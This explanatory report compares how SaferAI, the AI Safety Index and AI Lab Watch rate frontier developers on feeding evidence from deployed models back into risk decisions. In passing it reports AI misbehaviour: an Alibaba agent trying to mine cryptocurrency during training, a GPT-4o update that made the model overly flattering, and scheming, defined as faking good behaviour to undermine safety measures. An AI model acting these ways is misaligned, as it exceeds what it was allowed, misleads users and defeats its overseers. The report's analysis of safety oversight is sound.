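xAI also weakened its text during 2025. In the February version it committed to notify law enforcement "immediately", but in the August version it "may notify" them. The February version contained a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards, which the August version lacks.

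In a more troubling case, Stelling and colleagues report that xAI set specific capability thresholds in a draft framework, and its model Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, didn't contain them. This doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of the results, but it does show why a rater should ask both whether evidence led to a change and in which direction. A developer could respond to worrying evidence by raising a threshold, and technically that would be feedback too.

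SaferAI gives Cohere a score of zero for acting on the new risks it finds. Cohere's framework has few parts that new evidence could change, because it doesn't set a risk tolerance, capability thresholds or safeguard thresholds. It does rate harms by likelihood and severity, from low to very high, and SaferAI gives Cohere the highest score of any developer for setting priorities. But if Cohere learned that a harm was "high" instead of "medium", the framework doesn't specify which safeguard staff should add.

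Cohere also explains why it leaves out some risks, including nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves. It considers the studies of these risks too immature and says they often lack clear accounts of how the harm would happen. This position is defensible, but it depends on evidence that could change, and SaferAI criticizes Cohere for not saying what would make it reconsider.

### The other six developers

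The remaining developers say little about learning from deployed models. These are their closest promises:

| Developer | Closest promise |
|---|---|
| G42 | Report detailed results of capability tests to its governance board and executives at least every six months |
| Microsoft | Review the framework and retest models every six months, with senior executives responsible for risks |
| Amazon | Share patterns of threats with other developers and government agencies |
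| NVIDIA | Hold regular safety drills and ask engineering teams about early warning signs |
| Magic | Test models for dangerous capabilities every quarter |
| Naver | Test models every three months, or whenever performance increases sixfold |

Most of these promises are about regular testing, which is useful but covers only part of the problem. Naver gets 90% for how often it tests and 0% on both criteria for new risks. If it keeps its schedule, it should learn within about three months that one of its models has become more capable. But it makes no comparable promise to discover when criminals find a new use for a model whose capabilities haven't changed.

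NVIDIA's promise to interview its engineers is unusual because it could bring in evidence that doesn't fit any existing test. SaferAI gives NVIDIA 75% for its approach to risk culture, but only 10% for finding new risks and 0% for acting on them. NVIDIA's framework doesn't clearly explain how a warning sign an engineer mentions in an interview would change a risk assessment.

### What has changed since the scoring

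The promises described above come from version 2 of OpenAI's framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, the same versions METR lists in its comparison of the twelve frameworks. Anthropic has replaced its policy since SaferAI scored it.

Commitments have generally weakened since then, as the Future of Life Institute found in its July 2026 index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic leads that index with a C+. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, which is also its place in SaferAI's ranking, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

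Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 24 February 2026, after SaferAI had finished its assessment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes two main changes. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, arguing that some commitments only make sense if other companies match them. It also introduced Risk Reports, which go further than system cards by assessing the company's overall level of risk. GovAI notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards.

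The Risk Reports matter most for the feedback loop because they give staff a regular occasion to compare the last risk assessment with what has happened since. Anthropic's policy has sections on the reports' timing, contents and publication, and on how outside reviewers are chosen and what access they get. In the ransomware example, staff writing a report due in the fourth month would have had to repeat the 0.2% estimate or replace it. If they repeated it, an outside reviewer who knew about the suspicious accounts could have objected.

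SaferAI's scores for version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy can't simply carry over to version 3.0. The promise to specify evidence in advance was part of the rules for ASL-3 deployments, and version 3.0 covers the safety levels in an appendix of notes. Anthropic also scored 50% on the pausing criterion, which is worth 3.25% of the total. If that score fell to zero and nothing else changed, Anthropic would lose about 1.6 points and probably drop just behind OpenAI.

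Anthropic handled this change more openly than some earlier ones. Stelling and colleagues credit the company with publishing extensive reasons for version 3.0. They had criticised it for giving no justification when it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard one week before releasing Claude Opus 4, which required that standard. Because the reasons for version 3.0 are public, outsiders can at least debate whether the evidence supports the new rule.

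The value of the new promises is disputed. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi counts the periodic Risk Reports among the commitments that matter most, but also argues that the policy depends on trust because Anthropic can change it at any time. Comparing each report with the last could provide some evidence about whether that trust is justified. SaferAI's current method would miss this evidence because it credits the promise to write Risk Reports, whether or not the reports change in response to what Anthropic learns.

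## How much does the AI Safety Index say about learning from deployed models?

Reviewers for the AI Safety Index see evidence that SaferAI's ratings leave out, such as real incidents, misuse reports and companies' survey answers. Some of it shows companies carrying out parts of the feedback loop from deployment to risk decisions. But the index doesn't grade that loop, and readers can't work out a grade from the ones it gives. The evidence that the Future of Life Institute publishes alongside the grades is more informative than the grades.

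### How the reviewers reach a grade

The institute published the Summer 2026 edition, its fourth, in July. It covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Only the first five have published a safety framework, and of the nine, SaferAI's paper covers only those five.

Staff at the institute collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). They stopped collecting on 3 June 2026. For each domain, they prepare a grading sheet with the evidence on each company for every indicator.

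In April they also emailed each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. This was the first time since the first edition that xAI had not answered.

Seven outside experts then grade the companies. Six work at universities, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Robert Trager of Oxford, and the seventh, Sneha Revanur, runs the campaign group Encode. All are volunteers, according to the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary. They grade only the domains that match their expertise.

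A reviewer reads the sheet for a domain and gives each company a single letter grade. The institute sets no weights for the indicators, so one reviewer might judge safety frameworks mainly on their thresholds and another mainly on who makes the decisions. Staff convert the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and average them to get the domain score. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

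Each sheet also describes the letter grades. An A for safety frameworks requires clear risk identification, modelling, thresholds, mitigations and governance, with strong accountability and documentation. An A for current harms requires no meaningful failures and strong resistance to attacks. Neither description mentions revising a risk assessment after release, so a reviewer who followed them closely could grade both domains without considering whether a company had learned anything from its deployed models.

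### The grades

This table gives the overall grades and the grades for the three domains with the most evidence about the loop.

| Company | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C | C | B- |
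| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | C- | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | D- | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | D- | C- | D |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | Not rated | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

The institute's report gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text. The C fits the scores better because the table appears to round down. Anthropic's 2.66 is listed as a C+ even though it is closer to a B- (2.7), and OpenAI's 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

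Some of the changes since Winter 2025 may reflect changes in the index itself. The institute kept 35 indicators and added two, on safety incidents and on military use. Both are in the current harms domain, which now has nine indicators. A company could therefore lose marks there for conduct that no earlier indicator covered. Trager also joined the panel for this edition.

### What reviewers saw about monitoring

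The safety frameworks domain, for which the panel grades evidence that SaferAI supplied, also follows SaferAI's structure. Its four indicators match SaferAI's four dimensions.

The grading sheet condenses SaferAI's 65 criteria into 13 rows. The Risk Treatment indicator has two of them, one on safeguards and one on continuous monitoring, which reviewers are meant to consider from training through deployment. The monitoring row covers comparing results with thresholds the company set in advance. Companies set thresholds for risks they already know about, so the row has no obvious place for a new risk that appears once a model is in use.

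For three of the five companies, reviewers saw newer frameworks than the ones SaferAI scored. Google DeepMind's entry comes closest to describing the whole loop. Version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, provides for monitoring that detects and reports incidents (step 1). What the company learns feeds into its tools, training, processes and policies, and "may" lead it to update its safety cases, its safeguards and its estimates of the remaining risk (step 4). As in version 3.0, the word "may" leaves the company free to change nothing. Material changes to a safety case go to a governance body for review.

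Anthropic promises to reassess its risks in Risk Reports every three to six months, which puts step 4 on a schedule. Each report must also review earlier reports and decisions, including changes to safeguards and any goals the company missed. This review is the kind of record step 5 requires, but SaferAI has no criterion that credits it.

A separate row, on unknown risks, includes another promise from Anthropic. It comes from the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers its duties under Californian and European law and was last updated in March 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's sheet, Anthropic identifies risks partly through "insights from monitoring deployed models" and from investigating serious incidents. SaferAI's 0% for Anthropic on finding new risks is therefore out of date, although the promise is brief and the sheet has no detail on how the process works.

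OpenAI's entry on continuous monitoring covers only work before release, which consists of automated tests, deeper tests by experts, and two reports to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI does gather some evidence after release. The sheet on risk assessment lists a bug bounty that pays outsiders to find jailbreaks of GPT-5.5's biological safeguards. A successful jailbreak would be useful evidence for step 1, but the bounty belongs to a separate domain, and reviewers grade it as part of the company's testing.

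Meta has the highest SaferAI score for new risks, but its entry on monitoring contains little. In its April 2026 framework, Meta says safeguards "may be re-evaluated periodically" and calls for research into better ways to monitor deployed models. Its strongest commitment, to expert workshops, appears in the row on risk modelling, so a reviewer who looked only at the monitoring row would miss it.

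xAI watches how people use Grok on the social network X and checks whether its benchmarks are still adequate. This is step 1, and the sheet contains nothing about how an observation would reach a risk assessment.

Reviewers may have given all this very little weight. The institute's summary of their comments on the domain covers pause commitments, vague thresholds, weak oversight and unclear authority, but not monitoring after release.

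### Who receives the evidence

The Risk Governance indicator is the main source on step 3, in which somebody takes a finding to the person responsible for the risk assessment. It covers who makes decisions, who oversees them, how staff raise concerns and what the company discloses.

Anthropic has the most detailed process for reporting incidents. Staff report an "AI Event" to an AI Incident Commander, and the security or safeguards team conducts a technical investigation to determine whether it is a serious incident. The company trains relevant employees in these duties. The process is for reporting to the authorities, and nothing in the sheet connects the incident commander with the people who write the next Risk Report, though such a connection may well exist inside the company.

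Meta names the person who should receive new findings. Its Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for risk assessments, safeguards, framework updates and the preparedness reports that Meta publishes with its models. The Chief AI Officer supervises this work and approves deployments. Having one executive responsible for every document that new evidence might change is an advantage, but the sheet doesn't show how the abuse team's findings would reach the director.

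At OpenAI, company leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and a committee of the board can reverse the leaders' decision. Reviewers criticised Google DeepMind for describing "escalation procedures" without naming a decision-maker. xAI assigns owners to risks but doesn't define who decides on deployment. One reviewer called its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

The sheet lists related legal requirements beside the companies' entries. One, from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, requires signatories to keep a changelog explaining how and why they changed their framework. This is close to step 5. But the institute tells reviewers to treat such material as context, and they don't have to mark a company down for lacking a changelog.

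### What companies did after something went wrong

One of the two new indicators, Major Safety Incidents and Response, covers whether a company disclosed a particular harmful incident and whether it took corrective action. This makes it the indicator most likely to show whether the company's feedback loop works.

The most instructive entry concerns a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured nearly 30. According to press reports that the institute cites, twelve OpenAI employees had flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT and recommended notifying the police. OpenAI allegedly rejected the recommendation and only banned the account, eight months before the attack. The attacker then opened a second account, which OpenAI failed to detect.

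OpenAI initially defended its decision, saying the account hadn't met its threshold of a credible or imminent plan. After the shooting it made its criteria for referring users to the police more flexible, brought in mental health and behavioural experts, and committed to a direct point of contact with Canadian police.

If these reports are accurate, steps 1 and 2 worked and the finding reached people who could act on it. They left the threshold for calling the police unchanged, and OpenAI changed it only after people had died. The ban did not fix that rule, just as banning the accounts in the ransomware case would not have fixed the faulty filter. A threshold for calling the police is different from the capability thresholds in a safety framework. Still, few public cases show so clearly how, and how late, a developer changed a rule in response to evidence from use.

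The entries for the other four companies show less of the loop:

- Anthropic detected a spying campaign in September 2025 that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty targets. Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts, notified those affected and published a report (steps 1, 2 and 5). Critics wanted more technical detail. The sheet doesn't record any change to a safeguard or risk estimate.
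- xAI's Grok produced about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, and researchers estimated that around 23,000 depicted children. xAI first blamed users. Eleven days later it announced technical restrictions on Grok's account on X (step 4), but investigators found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app.
- Google faces a lawsuit alleging that its Gemini chatbot drove a man to suicide. Google answered that Gemini had identified itself as an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. The sheet lists no change that followed.
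- Meta allegedly let minors use romantic chatbots despite repeated warnings from its own integrity staff, according to court filings by New Mexico's attorney general. Meta called this account inaccurate and selective. If it is true, the evidence reached senior leaders and they overruled it, so the failure came at step 4.

The xAI case shows why outside checks matter. The company's announcement made the correction look complete, and reviewers knew otherwise only because journalists had tested the app.

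Most of these cases involve harms to individuals, while safety frameworks are mainly about catastrophes. A company could have a poor process for protecting vulnerable users and a good one for biological risks, or the reverse. The cases are still indirect evidence of how a company handles catastrophic risks, because it has to notice, pass on and act on both kinds of problem.

The indicator may also penalise openness. The spying campaign is on Anthropic's record because Anthropic found and disclosed it. A company that never looked for such a campaign would have a cleaner record. Reviewers can allow for this, but the institute doesn't publish how each one weighed the harm against the response.

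### Credit for publishing and credit for acting

Serious Incident Reporting and Government Notifications, an indicator in the information sharing domain, mostly concerns step 5. This is what reviewers saw:

| Developer | Notifying governments | Informing the public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reports serious incidents within legal deadlines | Misuse reports in March, August and November 2025, and figures on banned accounts |
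| OpenAI | No written requirement to notify any outside body | Eight misuse reports between February 2024 and February 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Aims to share information if a model reaches a critical capability and poses an unmitigated risk to public safety | One misuse report, in January 2025 |
| Meta | Gives summaries of risks from internal use, as appropriate | Promises to update a model's preparedness report after a major incident |
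| xAI | Nothing found | Intends to publish updates on its risk management |

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In February 2026, the forum announced that its members had shared such information, but it did not disclose which companies had shared what.

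The institute lists OpenAI's regular misuse reports among the company's three progress highlights. The reports identify the groups behind the misuse, describe their tactics and give the number of accounts OpenAI banned. They are valuable because other developers can look for the same tactics and outsiders can learn what misuse looks like in practice. They are also good evidence for steps 1 and 2, because OpenAI had to find and analyse the misuse before it could describe it.

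But a company can publish such a report without changing anything else. In the ransomware example, the developer could have described the group and its trick and left its risk estimate alone. It would still have earned credit under this indicator, while a developer that corrected the estimate and rebuilt the filter without publishing a report would not. The number of reports is ambiguous too, since a company that publishes eight rather than one may be better at detecting misuse, have more misuse to detect, or have a larger communications team.

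Meta's promise is more useful for judging step 4, although Meta has published less. A preparedness report contains the risk assessment, the test results, the safeguards and the reasons for releasing the model. If Meta updates one after a major incident, readers can compare the two versions to see what changed in the assessment. Meta made the promise in April 2026, less than two months before the institute stopped collecting evidence, and the sheet contains no example of an updated report.

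### What the survey added

Nearly half of the survey questions are about whistleblowing. Nine are about safety practices, frameworks and teams, and some of the answers appear in the grading sheets.

OpenAI's disclosures are the most relevant. It told the institute that it has formal incident response plans, with escalation thresholds and on-call staff, and that it has built lessons from past incidents into those plans. It can also withdraw a model worldwide and return to an earlier version. It did this in 2025 after finding that an update to GPT-4o had made the model too flattering, a clear case of evidence from use reversing a deployment decision. OpenAI also reported new mental health tests, which it has run before release since GPT-5.3. The sheet doesn't link those tests to a particular incident, though they address the kind of harm alleged in several lawsuits against the company.

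The survey also covered whether companies have put their frameworks into practice. Anthropic answered that most of the policies and safeguards in its framework were fully operational. The sheet has the same entry for Meta and lists the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. The companies reported this themselves, and "in progress" could mean anything from a few unfinished details to a largely unbuilt system.

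At least one survey answer seems to be in the wrong place. Alibaba Cloud's entry in the sheet lists an emergency drill within the past year, a named incident commander and a tested ability to withdraw a model within 12 hours, but Alibaba Cloud didn't return the survey. The answer may belong to Z.ai, which did, and which the institute praises for "meaningful incident-response infrastructure". Reviewers credited Alibaba with properly handling an incident in which one of its AI agents tried to mine cryptocurrency during training. It is impossible to tell whether the survey answer influenced them.

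### Why nobody can extract a grade for the loop

The four indicators most relevant to learning from deployed models are spread across three domains, and reviewers grade only whole domains. The institute also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. OpenAI's average grade of C+ for safety frameworks could therefore reflect good governance and poor monitoring, or the reverse.

As a rough illustration, if every indicator counted equally within its domain, one safety frameworks indicator would make up a quarter of a sixth, or 1/24, of the overall score.

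| Indicator | Steps it mainly concerns | Share of overall score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Treatment | 1 and 4 | 1/24 (4.2%) |
| Risk Governance | 3 and 5 | 1/24 (4.2%) |
| Major Safety Incidents and Response | 1 to 5, for particular incidents | 1/54 (1.9%) |
| Serious Incident Reporting and Government Notifications | 5 | 1/60 (1.7%) |
| All four | | 11.9% |

Feeding post-deployment evidence back into risk decisions would account for much less than 11.9% of the overall score, because each indicator also covers other things. Monitoring is one of two rows under Risk Treatment, so it might account for about 2%, and part of that row concerns tests before release. Moving from an F to an A on all of Risk Treatment would raise a company's overall score by only 0.17 points, less than the gap of at least 0.3 points between neighbouring letter grades.

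These figures are hypothetical, since reviewers choose their own weights. A reviewer who cared a great deal about incidents could have based the grade for current harms on them. This flexibility is an advantage over SaferAI's fixed weights, because an expert can give a failing grade for one broken step, while a formula would average that step with the others. But readers can't find out whether any reviewer did so.

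The institute could fix much of this without changing its method by asking reviewers to grade learning from deployment separately, using evidence already in the sheets. The grade would still depend on the reviewers' judgement, but readers would know what that judgement was.

### An advocate as assessor

Critics can object that the Future of Life Institute campaigns on the issues it assesses. Its summary describes one purpose of the index as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that development would be safe and controllable. The institute's report refers to the statement as the institute's own.

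The objection has some merit. A company could manage its risks well and still think a ban was bad policy, so refusing to sign isn't evidence of poor safety practice. Companies also get credit on another indicator for answering the institute's survey. If the indicators were weighted equally, endorsing the statement would count as much as the whole indicator on reporting serious incidents. The panel isn't neutral on policy either. David Krueger, one of the reviewers, initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Revanur's group campaigns for regulation.

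The statement seems to have had little effect on the grades. Z.ai's chief executive signed it, and no one in the leadership of the other eight companies did. Z.ai also answered the survey. It still received a D for information sharing, the same grade as Alibaba Cloud and xAI, which did neither. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where only a few employees signed, took the top three places in that domain.

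Reviewers, rather than the institute's staff, assign the grades. Staff chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and publish the grading sheets with links to most of the sources, so readers can check the facts about any company. But staff choose the indicators and decide what goes into the sheets, which is where a campaigning organisation could influence the result most. The bigger problem for judging the feedback loop is that so few of the indicators cover what a company changed after learning something new.

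## What does AI Lab Watch measure, and why do assessors rank the same developers differently?

AI Lab Watch (2025), the scorecard that Zach Stein-Perlman ran until September 2025, has no category for what a company changes after learning something new about a model in use. It is most useful here as a comparison with SaferAI's ratings. Stein-Perlman scores Google DeepMind about four times as high as Meta, while SaferAI scores the two almost equally, and enough of the arithmetic is public to explain the difference.

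### Seven categories

Stein-Perlman grouped his criteria into seven weighted categories. The table gives the scores as of 13 July 2025 for the five companies that SaferAI and the AI Safety Index also rate. Microsoft scored 3% overall and DeepSeek 1%.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% |
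| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted total | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% |

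Risk assessment, the category with the most weight, is mainly about tests. Companies should measure whether their models have dangerous capabilities or are close to having them, and run uplift experiments, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Scheming is when a model fakes good behaviour and undermines safety measures to gain power. The security category covers protecting a company's code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from the most capable hacking organisations.

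Three of AI Lab Watch's categories overlap with the feedback loop. Under misuse prevention, companies should prepare to stop catastrophic misuse through their APIs once their models could enable it. The filter in the ransomware example would belong here. Under scheming risk prevention, a company that can't reliably prevent scheming should prepare to catch some of the models that do it, which means monitoring the models as well as their users. Under information sharing, companies should tell others about incidents, risks and capabilities, which covers the disclosure half of step 5.

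None of the seven categories measures whether a company changes its risk assessments in response to evidence from deployed models. A company can earn credit for describing a problem without revising its estimate of the risk, as it can under the AI Safety Index's indicator on incident reporting.

Stein-Perlman's method of setting weights also tends to give the feedback loop less weight. According to AI Lab Watch, the weights depend on how important a criterion currently is for safety and how much signal it provides. Outsiders can see very little of how findings get from an abuse team to whoever is responsible for a risk assessment. An assessor who thought this step was vital might therefore still give it a small weight, because the public evidence would hardly distinguish a good company from a bad one.

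### How the scorecard changed, and how it ended

The first version of AI Lab Watch appeared in 2024, with categories that included deployment, training, security, internal governance and alignment research. One critic complained that it gave too many points for voluntary commitments, which companies can easily break. A new version replaced it in May 2025, and Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he had redone the content from scratch.

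The new version no longer has an internal governance category, so the scorecard has no obvious place for step 3, in which a finding reaches the person responsible for the risk. It also has little place for companies' promises, which Stein-Perlman listed on a separate page. In *AI companies' commitments*, he describes that page as unconnected to the scorecard and argues that a company should announce the good actions it plans to take and, where relevant, show that it is taking them.

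Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't "feel great" about AI Lab Watch's numbers and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When a reader, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, asked why the site then displayed so many numbers, Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any available substitute. Another reader asked what a score of 37% or 50% meant, which is a fair question because the scores and weights are largely one person's judgement calls. SaferAI's scores also involve judgement, but SaferAI defines each step of its scale and has other researchers review every score.

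In *Questions for labs*, Stein-Perlman reports also asking several developers for unpublished information and receiving almost nothing in a week. One person replied in a personal capacity but didn't answer any of the questions. By contrast, five of nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey. A developer with a good but undocumented feedback process could therefore describe it to the institute's reviewers, while AI Lab Watch depended on public information.

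The scorecard was last updated on 15 September 2025, before Anthropic's Risk Reports and the 2026 frameworks of Meta and Google DeepMind. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), the last post on its blog, is about lobbying and doesn't explain why the updates stopped. Stein-Perlman had launched the project alone and without funding, and had asked for help finding an organisation to host it.

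### Checking the argument behind a safety claim

Stein-Perlman also built a companion site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, which examines what companies conclude from their tests for dangerous capabilities. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* he called it approximately the only such analysis he knew of. The site was still in beta, and he planned to extend it to safeguards and safety cases. Reletter's *AI Lab Watch*, a directory page for the blog, quotes his description of it as "mostly a reference work for AI safety professionals".

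In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, he writes that models often seem to do well on tests of dangerous skills, especially biological and cyber ones. His main criticism is that companies declare their models safe anyway, usually without explaining how the published results support that conclusion. OpenAI, for example, said its models didn't meaningfully help novices create biological threats, but he found no justification for that claim. He also argues that companies underestimate their models because their tests don't draw out the models' full abilities.

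This criticism is relevant to step 2, because analysts can work out which assumption a new finding contradicts only if someone has stated the assumptions. If the developer in the ransomware example had written only that its tests showed low risk, the filter's later failures would not have contradicted any stated assumption.

Developers had previously said that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. During 2025, some began to say that a model might have them but that safeguards kept it safe, a change Stein-Perlman describes in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. He judged that some companies' safeguards against misuse through an API seemed adequate if enabled, though it was unclear whether they always were. He considered other companies' safeguards opaque and dubious.

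Post-deployment evidence matters more under the newer argument, in which the filter is the main reason the model is safe. Every successful jailbreak is then evidence about whether the model should still be available, whereas a jailbreak does little harm if the model can't help with a biological weapon at all. Usage records could also show whether the safeguards were on all the time, which Stein-Perlman couldn't tell from published reports.

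### Five developers, several rankings

The table compares totals for the five developers that all three assessors cover, with each developer's rank among the five in brackets. The Summer 2025 index figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), published in the same month as the AI Lab Watch scores. Both editions of the index use a scale from 0 to 4.3.

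| Developer | SaferAI, total | SaferAI, new risks only | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Index, Summer 2025 | Index, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% (1) | 5% (4=) | 27% (1) | 2.64 (1) | 2.66 (1) |
| OpenAI | 33% (2) | 10% (2=) | 17% (3) | 2.10 (2) | 2.28 (2) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% (4) | 10% (2=) | 21% (2) | 1.76 (3) | 2.01 (3) |
| Meta | 21% (3) | 63% (1) | 5% (4) | 1.06 (5) | 1.32 (4) |
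| xAI | 16% (5) | 5% (4=) | 3% (5) | 1.23 (4) | 0.65 (5) |

The overall rankings are fairly similar. Anthropic is first in all of them, and most of the disagreements are about developers ranked next to each other. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the other assessors put it far behind. Stelling and colleagues cite slightly later AI Lab Watch scores of 20% for Google DeepMind and an unchanged 5% for Meta. The Summer 2026 index gives Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+.

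### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

Most of the gap comes from what the assessors read. In July 2025, Google DeepMind led Meta by 16.4 points on AI Lab Watch before rounding. Risk assessment accounted for 7.6 of those points and safety research for 3.9, together 70% of the lead. Stein-Perlman based both scores on public information about what companies had done. SaferAI now excludes most of that information because it reads only frameworks.

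Meta's scores show how much a developer's commitments can differ from its published evidence of practice. SaferAI gives Meta 41% for risk modelling, the highest of the twelve developers, because its framework commits to mapping how each catastrophic outcome could happen and describes example scenarios. But when Meta released its Llama 4 models, it said it had tested them for biological and cyber capabilities but didn't share the results, according to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. That helps explain why Meta has only 1% for risk assessment on AI Lab Watch. The low score could reflect either poor testing or good testing that Meta didn't publish.

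The AI Safety Index uses both kinds of evidence. In Summer 2026, its panel gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C- on safety frameworks, where it sees material from SaferAI. The gap was much wider on current harms (C and D-) and information sharing (B- and D+), where conduct and disclosure count for more. The panel therefore comes closest to SaferAI's near-tie when it grades the same kind of document as SaferAI.

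Google DeepMind would rank above Meta on AI Lab Watch however the categories were weighted, because it scores higher in all seven. With equal weights, Google DeepMind would total about 20% and Meta about 4%, almost the same as under the site's own weights.

SaferAI's ranking of Meta above Google DeepMind is much easier to reverse. In the earlier version of the paper, the two companies have the same combined score for risk identification, analysis and treatment, so Meta's entire lead comes from governance, where it scores 15% and Google DeepMind 11%. But Google DeepMind scores higher on risk treatment, with 27% against Meta's 20%. If that dimension counted for 40% of the total and the others for 20% each, Google DeepMind would lead by about 21.6% to 21.0%. With the weights unchanged, raising Google DeepMind's mark for its commitment to pause by one 25-point step would add 0.8 points to its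 total and close most of the gap.

Weights do matter for another pair. Stein-Perlman ranks Google DeepMind above OpenAI, while SaferAI and the index rank OpenAI higher. On AI Lab Watch, OpenAI scores higher in risk assessment, misuse prevention and information sharing, but Google DeepMind's advantage in research, planning and its work on scheming outweighs this. If Stein-Perlman had left out research and planning, OpenAI would have ranked higher.

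Dates are a weaker explanation for the different rankings of Meta and Google DeepMind. The assessors did look at different versions of the frameworks, and Stein-Perlman stopped before Meta published its April 2026 framework. But the index scored Google DeepMind 0.70 points above Meta in July 2025 and 0.69 points above it a year later. If dates were the main cause, that gap should have changed considerably. By contrast, xAI went from ahead of Meta in the 2025 edition to well behind it in 2026.

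Timing may have affected SaferAI's own comparison, though. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a July evidence sheet with the same criteria as SaferAI's, gave Google DeepMind 90% and Meta 25% for having a committee that advises management on risk decisions. Google DeepMind also led on oversight, 25% to 0%, but has since fallen behind Meta on governance overall. Part of the change may be because version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, published that September, no longer named its three councils.

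The last possible cause is discretionary wording. Stelling and colleagues attribute the different rankings partly to Google DeepMind's use of phrases such as "may be updated", and partly to Meta's more detailed commitments on risk modelling and monitoring after release. The wording does lower Google DeepMind's score, but monitoring explains less of the difference than it seems to. Meta's higher scores for new risks add about 0.66 points to its total, which is largely offset by the 0.62 points Google DeepMind gains from higher scores for checking safeguards and watching the outside world.

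Meta's advantage in wording may also have shrunk, because SaferAI scored an older version of Meta's framework, and the 2026 version is no firmer than Google DeepMind's about re-evaluating safeguards.

### A ranking based only on new risks

Ranking the twelve developers only by SaferAI's scores for monitoring new risks changes the order substantially. Meta rises from fourth to first, and Cohere rises from last to joint second with G42. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft share fourth place. Anthropic falls from first to joint seventh with Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Magic and Naver share last place.

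The two rankings have a correlation of about 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. This isn't surprising, since new risks count for so little of the total.

The order of developers in the new ranking is no more trustworthy. Nine of the twelve score between 0% and 10%, so a single sentence in a framework can move a company several places. If SaferAI raised Anthropic's mark for finding new risks from 0% to 10%, the company would go from joint seventh to joint fourth. Anthropic's separate compliance framework, which mentions learning from deployed models, might well justify that increase. Only Meta is far enough ahead to keep its place after a change like this.

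The ranking also measures only promises about unfamiliar risks. Anthropic's scheduled Risk Reports and OpenAI's withdrawal of its faulty GPT-4o update don't count toward it. A buyer, journalist or regulator couldn't use this column or any of the overall scores to tell which company learns most from its deployed models.

### What agreement is worth

All three assessors put Anthropic first, which looks like strong confirmation. How strong it is depends on how independently they reached that result.

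Suppose each assessor has an 80% chance of correctly identifying the safer of two companies, and neither company seems safer beforehand. If three assessors work independently and all choose the same company, the chance that they are right is about 98%. If all three repeat one source's conclusion, the chance is still 80%, because the second and third opinions provide no new evidence.

The real assessors fall somewhere in between. All of them depend heavily on what the companies publish, so a misleading claim in a system card or framework could deceive more than one of them. They also rely on each other. The index uses material from the other two, and SaferAI's paper cites AI Lab Watch for the finding that Grok 4 exceeded xAI's draft thresholds. A reader who sees that finding in both places might mistake it for two independent findings.

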